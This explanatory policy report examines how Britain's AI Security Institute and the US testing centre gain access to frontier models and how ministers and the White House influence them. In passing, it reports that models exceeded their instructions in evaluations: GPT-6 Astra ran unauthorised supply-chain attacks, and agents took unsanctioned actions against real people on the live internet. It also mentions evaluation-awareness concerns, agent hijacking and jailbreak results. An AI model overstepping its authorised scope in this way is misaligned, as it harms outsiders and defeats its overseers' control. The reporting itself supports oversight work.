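Civil servants at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested over 30 frontier models by December 2025, according to a minister's speech in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025). AISI had no legal right to test any of these models, which developers provide by agreement. Ministers control its department, so AISI depends on both developers and ministers, the parties most likely to want different findings.

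### Access by agreement

At a summit in November 2023, developers agreed to pre-deployment testing. However, Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that AISI could not get early access to some developers' models, and that a committee of MPs asked the next government to identify any developers that had refused.

AISI's access has widened since then, but it still depends on the companies' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreement as voluntary, and AISI also calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary. AISI signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

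Under these agreements, a developer may provide an unreleased version of a model, sometimes with its safeguards reduced. Testers want the safeguards reduced because they hide what the model can do, and a determined user may find a way around them. But the results then apply to a version that the public cannot use.

Developers also decide how long AISI has to test a model. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in 2024, describes three levels of testing. Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. A worrying result leads to tests with more manual work, which take another one to two weeks, and then to expert testing, which can take several weeks. AISI had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would be enough for only the light tests on this schedule.

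The same document says the science is not yet developed enough for AISI to certify a model as safe. AISI reports what it found and leaves the decision on release to the developer.

### One evaluation, from request to report

AISI designed and ran its evaluation of 1 December 2026, which tested whether OpenAI's models, with their safeguards disabled, could take over a well-protected network without human help. The test used a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), an American security company helped to build the network, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helped to review its defences.

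GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed but took a median of 42.6 hours. The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it.

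TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* says AISI shared its findings with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, before he spoke about AI on Monday 30 November. The public got them the next day, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released version had stricter safeguards.

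The NCSC published advice alongside the results, telling organisations to treat cyber-risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, to fix weaknesses within hours, and to disconnect old systems they cannot monitor. Its deputy technology chief warned that the results did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

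In its report, AISI cautioned that the network had automated protection but no human defenders, that some security features were off, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Several headlines nevertheless led with the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of the median time.

It is harder to tell what a developer sees before publication and whether it can remove anything. AISI's two posts on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview don't mention whether Anthropic read a draft or asked for changes. METR, by contrast, told readers that OpenAI's staff had to approve its post on Sol. AISI may have good reasons to redact a report, since details of a weakness could help an attacker, but it could still state in each report who reviewed the draft and what kinds of material they asked it to remove.

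Some findings reach the public through the developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. This is useful, but developers write these documents and can choose how serious a vulnerability sounds.

### What AISI has found and published

In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had finished it. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

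AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against strong defences, because the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for triggering alarms.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the same model. The table lists these with some of AISI's other cyber results from 2026.

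| Published | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower, a second simulated network | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, pre-release | Unauthorised attacks in a simulation | 29.2% of runs |
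| September | GPT-5.6 Sol | Unauthorised attacks in a simulation | 6.3% of runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 attempts |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No successes |

With only ten attempts each, the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be due to chance. If they were equally capable and succeeded nine times in 20 attempts between them, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had completed that test before. On Zero Energy, a model that succeeds in all 12 attempts could still have a true success rate as low as 74%, at the 95% confidence level.

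The May post also estimated how quickly cyber capabilities were growing. In November 2025 AISI thought the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its internal estimate was 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded that trend. Over a year, tasks would become 2.8 times as long at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second, so a government that planned around the older figure would have prepared for roughly half as much growth as the newer one implied. AISI published the new estimate about three months after making it.

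The September evaluation instead measured whether a model stays within its instructions. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra a security task in a simulation and recorded whether it attacked software outside the task's scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. Astra still occasionally completed one after AISI clarified the limits in its instructions. AISI considered the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently.

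OpenAI had reached a more reassuring conclusion. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and its safety document for the model adds that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's and AISI's results could both be correct, because OpenAI's simulation used its own staff's coding work, while AISI tested a cyber task with some safeguards off and drew on what had gone wrong in earlier incidents. A government relying only on OpenAI's tests would have heard that Astra was the safer model, but not that it was more than four times as likely as Sol to exceed its instructions in one dangerous setting.

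### Working for ministers

AISI's staff are close to the people who make AI policy. Transformer reports that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. This closeness helps findings reach someone who can act on them, and AISI seems to have much more influence over its government than its US counterpart has. But Leung's second job gives her a stake in policies that AISI's findings may support or undermine. The test in GAO's standards is what a reasonable outsider would conclude, and such a person could doubt that she is independent of the prime minister even if she never changes a result.

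AISI's letter to the prime minister shows how quickly advice can become part of a political campaign. On 29 November, AISI's directors wrote to Burnham about the growing risks of AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The next day he quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee, asked AISI to publish it, and called for an international agreement on AI. The letter also appeared on the government's website under the name of the prime minister's office.

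Burnham quoted the letter fairly, including the directors' statement that they "remain highly uncertain" whether AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Publishing the letter let everyone check his account of it. But the warning was an expert judgement that no test of a current model can settle, and it supported a policy the prime minister wanted.

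AISI may also gain from alarming findings. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that the latest budget added £500 million for AI testing, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. No public evidence suggests that ministers pressed AISI to exaggerate or that it exaggerated to get money. The incentive still matters because pressure for alarming findings makes warnings less reliable. AISI's staff wrongly expected the defences to hold in the case of Zero Energy, which counts slightly in AISI's favour.

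A government with different priorities could push in the other direction. In December 2025 AISI published its first report on trends in frontier AI. The science department, DSIT, announced it in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, and began its account of the findings with improvements in safeguards. DSIT gave half a sentence to the fact that the safeguards of every system tested could still be bypassed, then described how much longer this now took testers: several hours for a newer model, against minutes for an older one. A department can change the impression a report makes through the emphasis of its press release, without altering any figures. DSIT did say that the report was not intended to recommend policy, which at least kept the findings separate from the minister's conclusions.

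Early access for the prime minister also fits poorly with British practice on statistics. Ministers lost early access to the Office for National Statistics' figures in 2017, but Burnham saw AISI's cyber results before a major speech on AI. The case for early access is stronger for AISI's findings than for statistics, because a minister may need to prepare for an attack. This would justify telling the NCSC and any minister who has to respond, and AISI could log who received the findings and when.

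Parliament has found it harder to get answers. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. MPs who want to check how ministers use AISI's work need to be able to question AISI directly.

### Depending on developers

An evaluator that needs access to a developer's next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. AISI has described itself as a "constructive partner" to developers, a role that helps developers fix weaknesses but could make AISI reluctant to embarrass them. The government also has commercial hopes. When DSIT announced AISI's new name in February 2025, its press release quoted Anthropic's chief executive on how the company's model Claude might improve British public services.

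The Astra case is some evidence against this worry. AISI published a finding in September that contradicted OpenAI's public claims, and OpenAI still let AISI test a pre-release version of its next Astra model within about two months. But one case cannot show whether AISI softened its wording or avoided proposing a test that OpenAI would have refused.

Developers can also have legitimate complaints about AISI. In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took unauthorised action on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that most of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and some from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published its own account, noting that AISI had enabled internet access and switched off the model's cyber safeguards.

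AISI itself disclosed the incident, and in October it described security changes to its testing systems and the work that remained. These disclosures helped others judge what had gone wrong. The incident also gave developers a defensible reason to refuse the kind of access that produces the most informative results.

### The new name and the choice of subjects

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said its staff were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. "They are not politicians – nor should they be," he added. Sims reported in *Security Matters* that the institute would also start a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

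Kyle was directing which subjects AISI studied, and nothing he said told its scientists what to conclude. In a letter to MPs, Kyle (2025) argued that the new name better reflected AISI's focus on serious risks such as chemical weapons and cyber-attacks. His argument has some support, since the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* had included both safety and security from the start, and AISI's 2024 priorities already covered weapons and cyber-attacks.

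AISI also kept more of its old programme than the new name suggests. Since the name change, it has published research on how chatbots inform or mislead voters, how AI persuades people, and whether models would sabotage safety research. The September evaluation of Astra tested whether the model obeys its instructions, which many people would call a safety question.

The choice of what to test still affects what a government believes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in five is dangerous, and that each dangerous model is dangerous in exactly one of five equally likely areas. An evaluator catches 90% of dangers in the areas it tests and never raises a false alarm. If it tests all five areas, a model that passes has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. If a minister removes one area, the chance rises to 6.5%, even though the remaining tests are as accurate as before. Readers who see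 only "no serious risks found" will not know to allow for the missing area.

Kyle announced the change publicly, which let people object. Lord Chris Holmes' *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026), written to promote a law on AI, called the new name "not helpful" to public trust. A minister who quietly told AISI to drop a test during an evaluation would be harder to challenge, and might have done so because of the result they expected. AISI could reduce this risk by listing in each report the areas it did not test and who made that choice.

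### Should Parliament compel access?

The strongest reason for a statutory right of access is that developers with something to hide have the most reason to refuse a voluntary test. A critic quoted by PoliticsHome in 2024 warned that the British approach was "reliant on the goodwill" of AI companies. A law could also guarantee enough time for testing and stop a developer from supplying an older or weaker version. AISI could then publish an unwelcome finding without worrying about losing access to the next model.

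Ministers have mostly said that existing regulators should deal with AI where people use it, including when members of Parliament asked about statutory powers for AISI in July 2025 and binding regulatory functions in October 2025. This approach works reasonably well for a medical product, which a health regulator can inspect, but less well for a general-purpose model before release. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also points out that many regulators lack the resources, powers and technical expertise to oversee AI.

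The argument for voluntary testing is that a law can force a company to hand over a model but can't make it help the testers. OpenAI says its voluntary work with the British and American institutes has included joint testing of safeguards against biological misuse and quick fixes for the weaknesses they found. Engineers who expect a fine may let lawyers answer for them and offer only what the law requires. OpenAI has an interest in remaining free to refuse, but the concern about losing cooperation is reasonable, since much of AISI's best evidence comes from access that the public never gets.

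Security is another reason developers give for limiting access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the defence think tank RUSI, tries to specify the risks. Drawing on consultations with 39 experts, it rates the severity of seven risks, such as theft of the model or stolen passwords, for each of six types of access, from sending a model questions to seeing its training data. It also assigns protective measures to the developer, the evaluator or both. It recommends common levels of access across the industry, shared security standards, and regular revision as threats change.

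Under such a scheme, a developer that refused to let testers inspect a model's internal workings would have to say which risk it feared and why time limits or a secure facility would not be enough. Google supported the project, which excludes access by government regulators from its scope. The project also leaves open who makes the decision if the developer still refuses. AISI's July incident suggests another gap, because most of the seven risks concern harm to the model or the developer's secrets, but the agents in that incident threatened outsiders.

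Britain could let AISI keep asking developers for voluntary access, as it does now, and give a separate regulator the power to issue a formal order if a developer refused without a good reason. ESMA already moves from simple requests to binding decisions when it supervises credit rating agencies. Keeping the power outside AISI would make its questions feel less like an investigation. The law would also need to stop ministers and developers from altering AISI's findings, because a right of access alone would end AISI's dependence on developers' goodwill but not its dependence on ministers. Even then, an American developer could respond by delaying its products in Britain.

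Pressure for legislation has grown since September 2026, when the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough. On 12 October, Narayan said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), "We will legislate wherever necessary." The next day, Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) reported that the government planned to change legislation and its response to incidents. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British law.

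The prime minister's announcement at the end of November did not fill that gap. Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also promised to pass a cyber security and resilience bill, which would tighten the rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. As his office described it, the bill would place these duties on organisations that may be attacked, and would not oblige a developer to give AISI a model.

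## The US testing centre: voluntary access, halted reports and White House supervision

The US testing centre also depends on developers' consent, but its main troubles in 2026 came from its own government. According to press reports, White House officials forced out a director after four days, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments, and later had its staff report to them. These reports describe control over the centre's staff and what they may publish, but no public evidence shows that anyone altered a finding.

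Most of these events happened while the unit was called CAISI. By October it had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### What the agreements provide

Under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, the unit originally reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to Digital Watch's *US AI Safety Institute director steps down amid uncertainty*. Those agreements date from 2024. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated the two older ones to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The new agreements cover evaluations before and after release, and related research.

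CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, gives some idea of the access testers get in practice. To measure what the American comparison models could do, CAISI used versions without system-level safeguards, such as the separate filters that block dangerous requests. These versions still had their training to refuse such requests, so the scores may understate what a determined attacker could achieve. CAISI queried the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, a form of access that doesn't let testers inspect a model's internal workings.

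The centre's original remit covered only unclassified evaluations. When the Department of Commerce announced CAISI in 2025, in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, it also directed the centre to develop and conduct evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. In June 2026, an executive order gave classified testing of cyber capabilities to the Treasury and two security agencies.

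No law obliges a developer to give CAISI a model, and CAISI cannot block a release. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it, and its responsibilities are not written into law. A commerce secretary created CAISI by announcing it, and a successor could change its mission the same way.

The centre's mission contains a conflict of interest, because an organisation that promotes American AI has a motive to find that American AI is better. In his statement, Lutnick asked the centre to assess American and foreign models, but also to serve as industry's main contact in government and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

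### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Some were public, and others were private ones that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, summarised the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

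The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which a user rewords a forbidden request to get past a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

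Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST printed his statement above the results.

The results support only part of what he said. They give a company good reason not to build an agent on R1-0528 without extra protection, but they cannot show that foreign AI in general is dangerous, because every foreign model tested came from one company. NIST also overstated its evidence on cost. Its heading states that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, but the finding beneath it covers only one American model, which cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

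Critics also objected to the choice of tests. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the evaluation a political "hit piece". He himself develops models with few restrictions, so he has a stake in the argument, but several of his objections deserve an answer.

He complains, correctly, that outsiders cannot reproduce results from private benchmarks. But private questions have the advantage that a model cannot have seen them in training. Z.ai rated its model GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability, but on a private software test, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI could answer most of the complaint by letting AISI or a university panel inspect the private questions in confidence.

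Hartford also wanted comparisons with other open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because he suspects that most of them are easy to jailbreak. He calls OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss very easy to jailbreak, but misses that it was among the four American models CAISI tested. Still, one open-weight model is a small sample, and testing more would have helped to show whether the weakness was particular to DeepSeek.

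Hartford's objection about political bias is stronger. CAISI looked for Chinese Communist Party narratives in both countries' models, but he notes that it did not test American models for American bias. The White House chose the subject when it told CAISI, in its AI Action Plan, to evaluate Chinese models for party talking points and censorship. Governments may choose what to test, but this choice largely determined which country would look worse.

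Tom's Hardware added that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's newer V3.2 model. These objections concern which models and faults CAISI compared, and none shows that it measured anything wrongly. But a government that wants a flattering result can do much to produce one by choosing what to compare.

CAISI's later work includes findings that do not fit a claim that American AI dominates, which suggests that Lutnick's message did not dictate its results. In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, but found it more cost-efficient than a cheap OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks, according to NIST. In July it reported that publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2.

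### How far behind is a Chinese model?

Officials like to quote an estimate such as "eight months behind", so it matters how CAISI produces one. It combines results from many benchmarks with item response theory, a method from educational testing that rates models and tasks on the same scale. A common formula for the chance of success is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *a*)/400))

where *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model rated 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance. CAISI can then look up when American models reached the Chinese model's rating.

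How far GLM-5.2 trails American models depends on the tasks. When it came out in June 2026, it resembled an American model from December 2025 overall, a gap of about six months, but in cyber tasks it resembled one from February, a gap of about four months. A minister could accurately quote the six-month figure to reassure the public or the four-month figure to argue for a larger budget.

### Leadership, publication and reporting lines in 2026

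| 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns leaves as director after four days | The departure is public; unnamed sources say the White House asked him to resign |
| May | The announcement of the Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements disappears from the department's website | The removal is public; unnamed sources say the White House ordered it |
| June | Administration officials tell CAISI to stop publishing model assessments | Unnamed sources |
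| July | Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigns after three months | The department confirmed it; the reason is disputed |
| October | The White House plans to move three senior staff there | An unnamed White House official |
| November | The press learns that staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

Much of the account of April to June comes from a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and some officials thought he was removed because of the administration's dispute with that company. A more legitimate concern was that he would have led tests of his former employer's models. The usual remedy is to keep such a director out of decisions about that company. Dismissing him for the connection gives other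 experts reason to think their past employers may count against them.

The Journal reported on 9 June that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing while the administration implemented the new executive order. A White House spokeswoman's quoted reply praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. On 26 June Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026).

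Some reports still appeared during the halt. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, is dated 8 July but cites a share valuation from 17 July, so it must have appeared later. On 23 July UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered another Chinese model. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. Either officials made exceptions for Chinese models or the instruction never covered them.

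One subject did disappear from CAISI's reports. Its November 2025 assessment of an earlier Kimi model included a "CCP alignment score", as NIST shows, but the GLM-5.2 report has no section on censorship or propaganda. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick on 13 August whether CAISI would test for censorship and propaganda in future. Dropping the topic probably didn't help American developers, so it is weak evidence of favouritism towards them, but someone should still have published a reason.

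Khanna also wrote that the White House had ousted Fall. The department had told Curi that Fall was resigning, and a Commerce official said that his appointment was always temporary. Johnson noted in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the department gave no further details. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the centre. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had not done so by November.

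The Information, a technology news site, reported the plan to move three senior staff, who would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA summarised the report on 12 October. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick, the secretary responsible for the centre, had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage it. If so, White House supervision began around the time of Burns's removal and with Lutnick's consent.

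PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on 8 November that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to one of its own offices. The full Associated Press article, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, calls the centre an independent division of the Commerce Department. That overstates its earlier independence, because it already answered through NIST to a secretary whom the president can dismiss. The new arrangement shortens that chain of command. Its informality also matters, because a written order would have to state what the staff must report and whether the White House may comment on drafts. No such order seems to have become public since.

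### Does this amount to improper influence?

Altering a finding would leave evidence, such as a draft that differs from the published report for no technical reason, or a tester willing to describe being told to change the result. Neither has appeared. Transformer's sources said in July that CAISI was continuing to test models as before.

Transformer observed that where developers' safety documents list vulnerabilities found by AISI, they list none found by CAISI. This evidence is weaker because it has several possible explanations. Officials might have suppressed CAISI's findings, but CAISI may also have passed them on privately, and the difference could reflect AISI having more than three times as many staff.

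The halt in publication could mislead the public even if every finding is accurate. Suppose a government unit tests ten American and ten Chinese models and finds serious weaknesses in four of each. If it publishes only its reports on the Chinese models, readers will see four warnings about those and none about the American ones. Readers who take the missing reports to mean that the unit found no serious weaknesses in American models will think those models much safer than the unit does.

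Outsiders would also find it hardest to detect changes to findings that the centre does not publish. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the public benchmarks, but only the developer and the testers it admits can use an unreleased American model. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 had some protection, because AISI would have noticed if CAISI's half of the report had changed for political reasons. Routine joint testing of American models would protect those findings in the same way, as long as both governments could publish.

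It is also unclear which way any pressure would push the findings. The Associated Press cites critics who fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. But the officials who gained influence in June wanted security to count for more in model evaluation, and might prefer alarming results. According to the Journal, White House advisers such as David Sacks worried that overzealous testing would slow the release of new models. An evaluator who reports to people on both sides of this argument may find it safest to avoid strong conclusions.

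### The reasons for closer control

The administration defends secrecy on the grounds that frontier models can now carry out cyberattacks, so a public assessment might help an attacker. Budd accepted that the National Security Agency's expertise was needed, and saw no conflict between its work and publication by CAISI. Secrecy is much easier to justify for a specific weakness that a developer has yet to fix than for an overall score. The GLM-5.2 report included a score for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which got 57.2% on a test of building cyberattacks, with system-level safeguards off. Officials released that figure in July, so security does not explain a general ban on publishing scores for American models.

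Speaking to The Information, a White House official cited a different reason for moving the staff, poor coordination with the Commerce Department. This is plausible, since Transformer describes the centre as having little influence in mid-2026 over decisions on new models, even those it had tested. Experts who sit near decision-makers can explain a result before someone misuses it. But coordination requires officials to receive findings quickly, not to manage the testers.

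Some people quoted by the Associated Press argued that a place closer to the president could also bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre needs the money, although published figures for the shortfall differ. The Associated Press gives its budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026 and AISI's at almost six times as much. These figures imply similar budgets for AISI, about $80 million and just under $90 million. The main difference is that Transformer's figure for the centre includes a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, on top of the regular $10 million. The loan can pay for testing, but it doesn't give the centre a lasting income.

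Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favours executive discretion and secrecy. It also draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Closer supervision could therefore narrow what the centre studies even if nobody interferes with a result.

Developers have defended the centre, and OpenAI asked the administration to give it more resources and responsibilities. This support is only partly reassuring, because a company may value competent testers but may also prefer a voluntary civilian unit to security officials who could delay its products.

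### Putting the centre on a firmer footing

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in late June, would write the centre's existing role into law. It would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most a procedural rule allowed, and commission a study of whether it should leave NIST. A draft of a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and move the centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department, where it would license the organisations that audit AI companies.

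Transformer argues that a law would help protect the centre from political influence and make it harder to abolish. It would probably help the centre survive and recruit staff. But a law that only lists the centre's tasks would not prevent a repeat of the events of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics was also established by law, yet the president dismissed its commissioner over a jobs report. The centre's law would need to bar outside officials from changing its methods or conclusions and allow the director to be removed only for stated causes, though the courts might not accept that limit on the president.

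Moving the centre would change the pressures on it more than reduce them. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving it to the energy department, the state department or the Pentagon, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety. But the Pentagon buys from AI companies and is in a court dispute with Anthropic. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre sponsored by the Commerce Department. An outside organisation normally runs such a centre under a government contract, so the White House could not simply reassign its staff, but the laboratory would still depend on the department for money. The proposal also asks the laboratory to promote American AI abroad, which would give it the same conflict of missions as CAISI.

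A fixed duty to publish would address the June instruction more directly. Congress could require a summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days of a model's release, with dangerous details in a classified annex. It could also require a yearly count of the evaluations the centre had completed, published and withheld, stating who withheld each one and on what grounds. The federal road safety agency already publishes its crash-test results, although these are much less useful to criminals than the results of a cyber evaluation might be.

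The law could produce fewer findings because developers provide their models voluntarily, and a company that knows an unwelcome report will appear within 60 days may decide not to take part. A duty to publish therefore works best if developers also have a duty to provide their models.

Congress could create that second duty without giving the testers power to block a release. Every large developer would have to submit its most capable models, the centre would report what it found, and a separate authority would decide whether to act. The Great American AI Act would similarly require developers to hire a licensed private auditor without requiring them to follow its recommendations. Politicians and companies have less reason to capture testers who cannot stop a product, and the arrangement would partly address Sacks's worry about delay.

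It would not remove the pressure entirely. If testing needs 20 business days, the requirement itself can delay a release by four weeks. Other officials can act on the testers' findings, and the department that houses the centre also controls exports. A developer would still care a great deal about a report's wording if that wording could lose it foreign customers.

Congress may soon have more reason to act, because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for wide-ranging oversight of AI companies and of the government's ties to them. It also cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, who helped to draft the Great American AI Act, is reworking a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require audits where AI systems help to build new models. Committees could ask the testing centre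 for its drafts, instructions and publication decisions, which would be the most direct way to find out whether anyone changed a finding. They would need to direct their questions to the officials who gave the instructions, because the testers have lost two directors in a year and may see another investigation as a further threat.

New York has meanwhile started its own testing programme at a Binghamton University research centre with more than 80 scientists. The White House has no authority over the centre's staff. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it cannot replace federal tests of models before release.

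## Executive Order 14409 and the decisions on Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

While the White House was restricting what the testing centre could publish, it also gave security agencies their own way to judge frontier models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decide how good at hacking a model must be before the government asks for early access to it. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two Anthropic models, and by the end of June OpenAI had limited its next models at the government's request. The order's test is classified, so outsiders have had to infer from letters, company statements and leaks how much the technical findings counted.

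### What the order asks of developers

The order appears in the Federal Register (2026) as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a test and a framework for using it.

The test is a classified benchmark of a model's cyber capabilities, and a model that scores above a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and other Pentagon officials. NIST, which houses the civilian testing centre, is consulted on the design of the process but is not on the list of those consulted on whether a model is covered.

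The order is ambiguous about what the director determines. Taken literally, it has him set the threshold, and a later clause says "the Federal Government" decides whether a particular model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as giving him both decisions. That is probably how it works in practice, since the NSA is best placed to run a classified test.

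The framework lets a developer ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The partners receive the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order sets no limit on how long they may have the model before everyone else, so a public release could come well over a month after the government first gets access.

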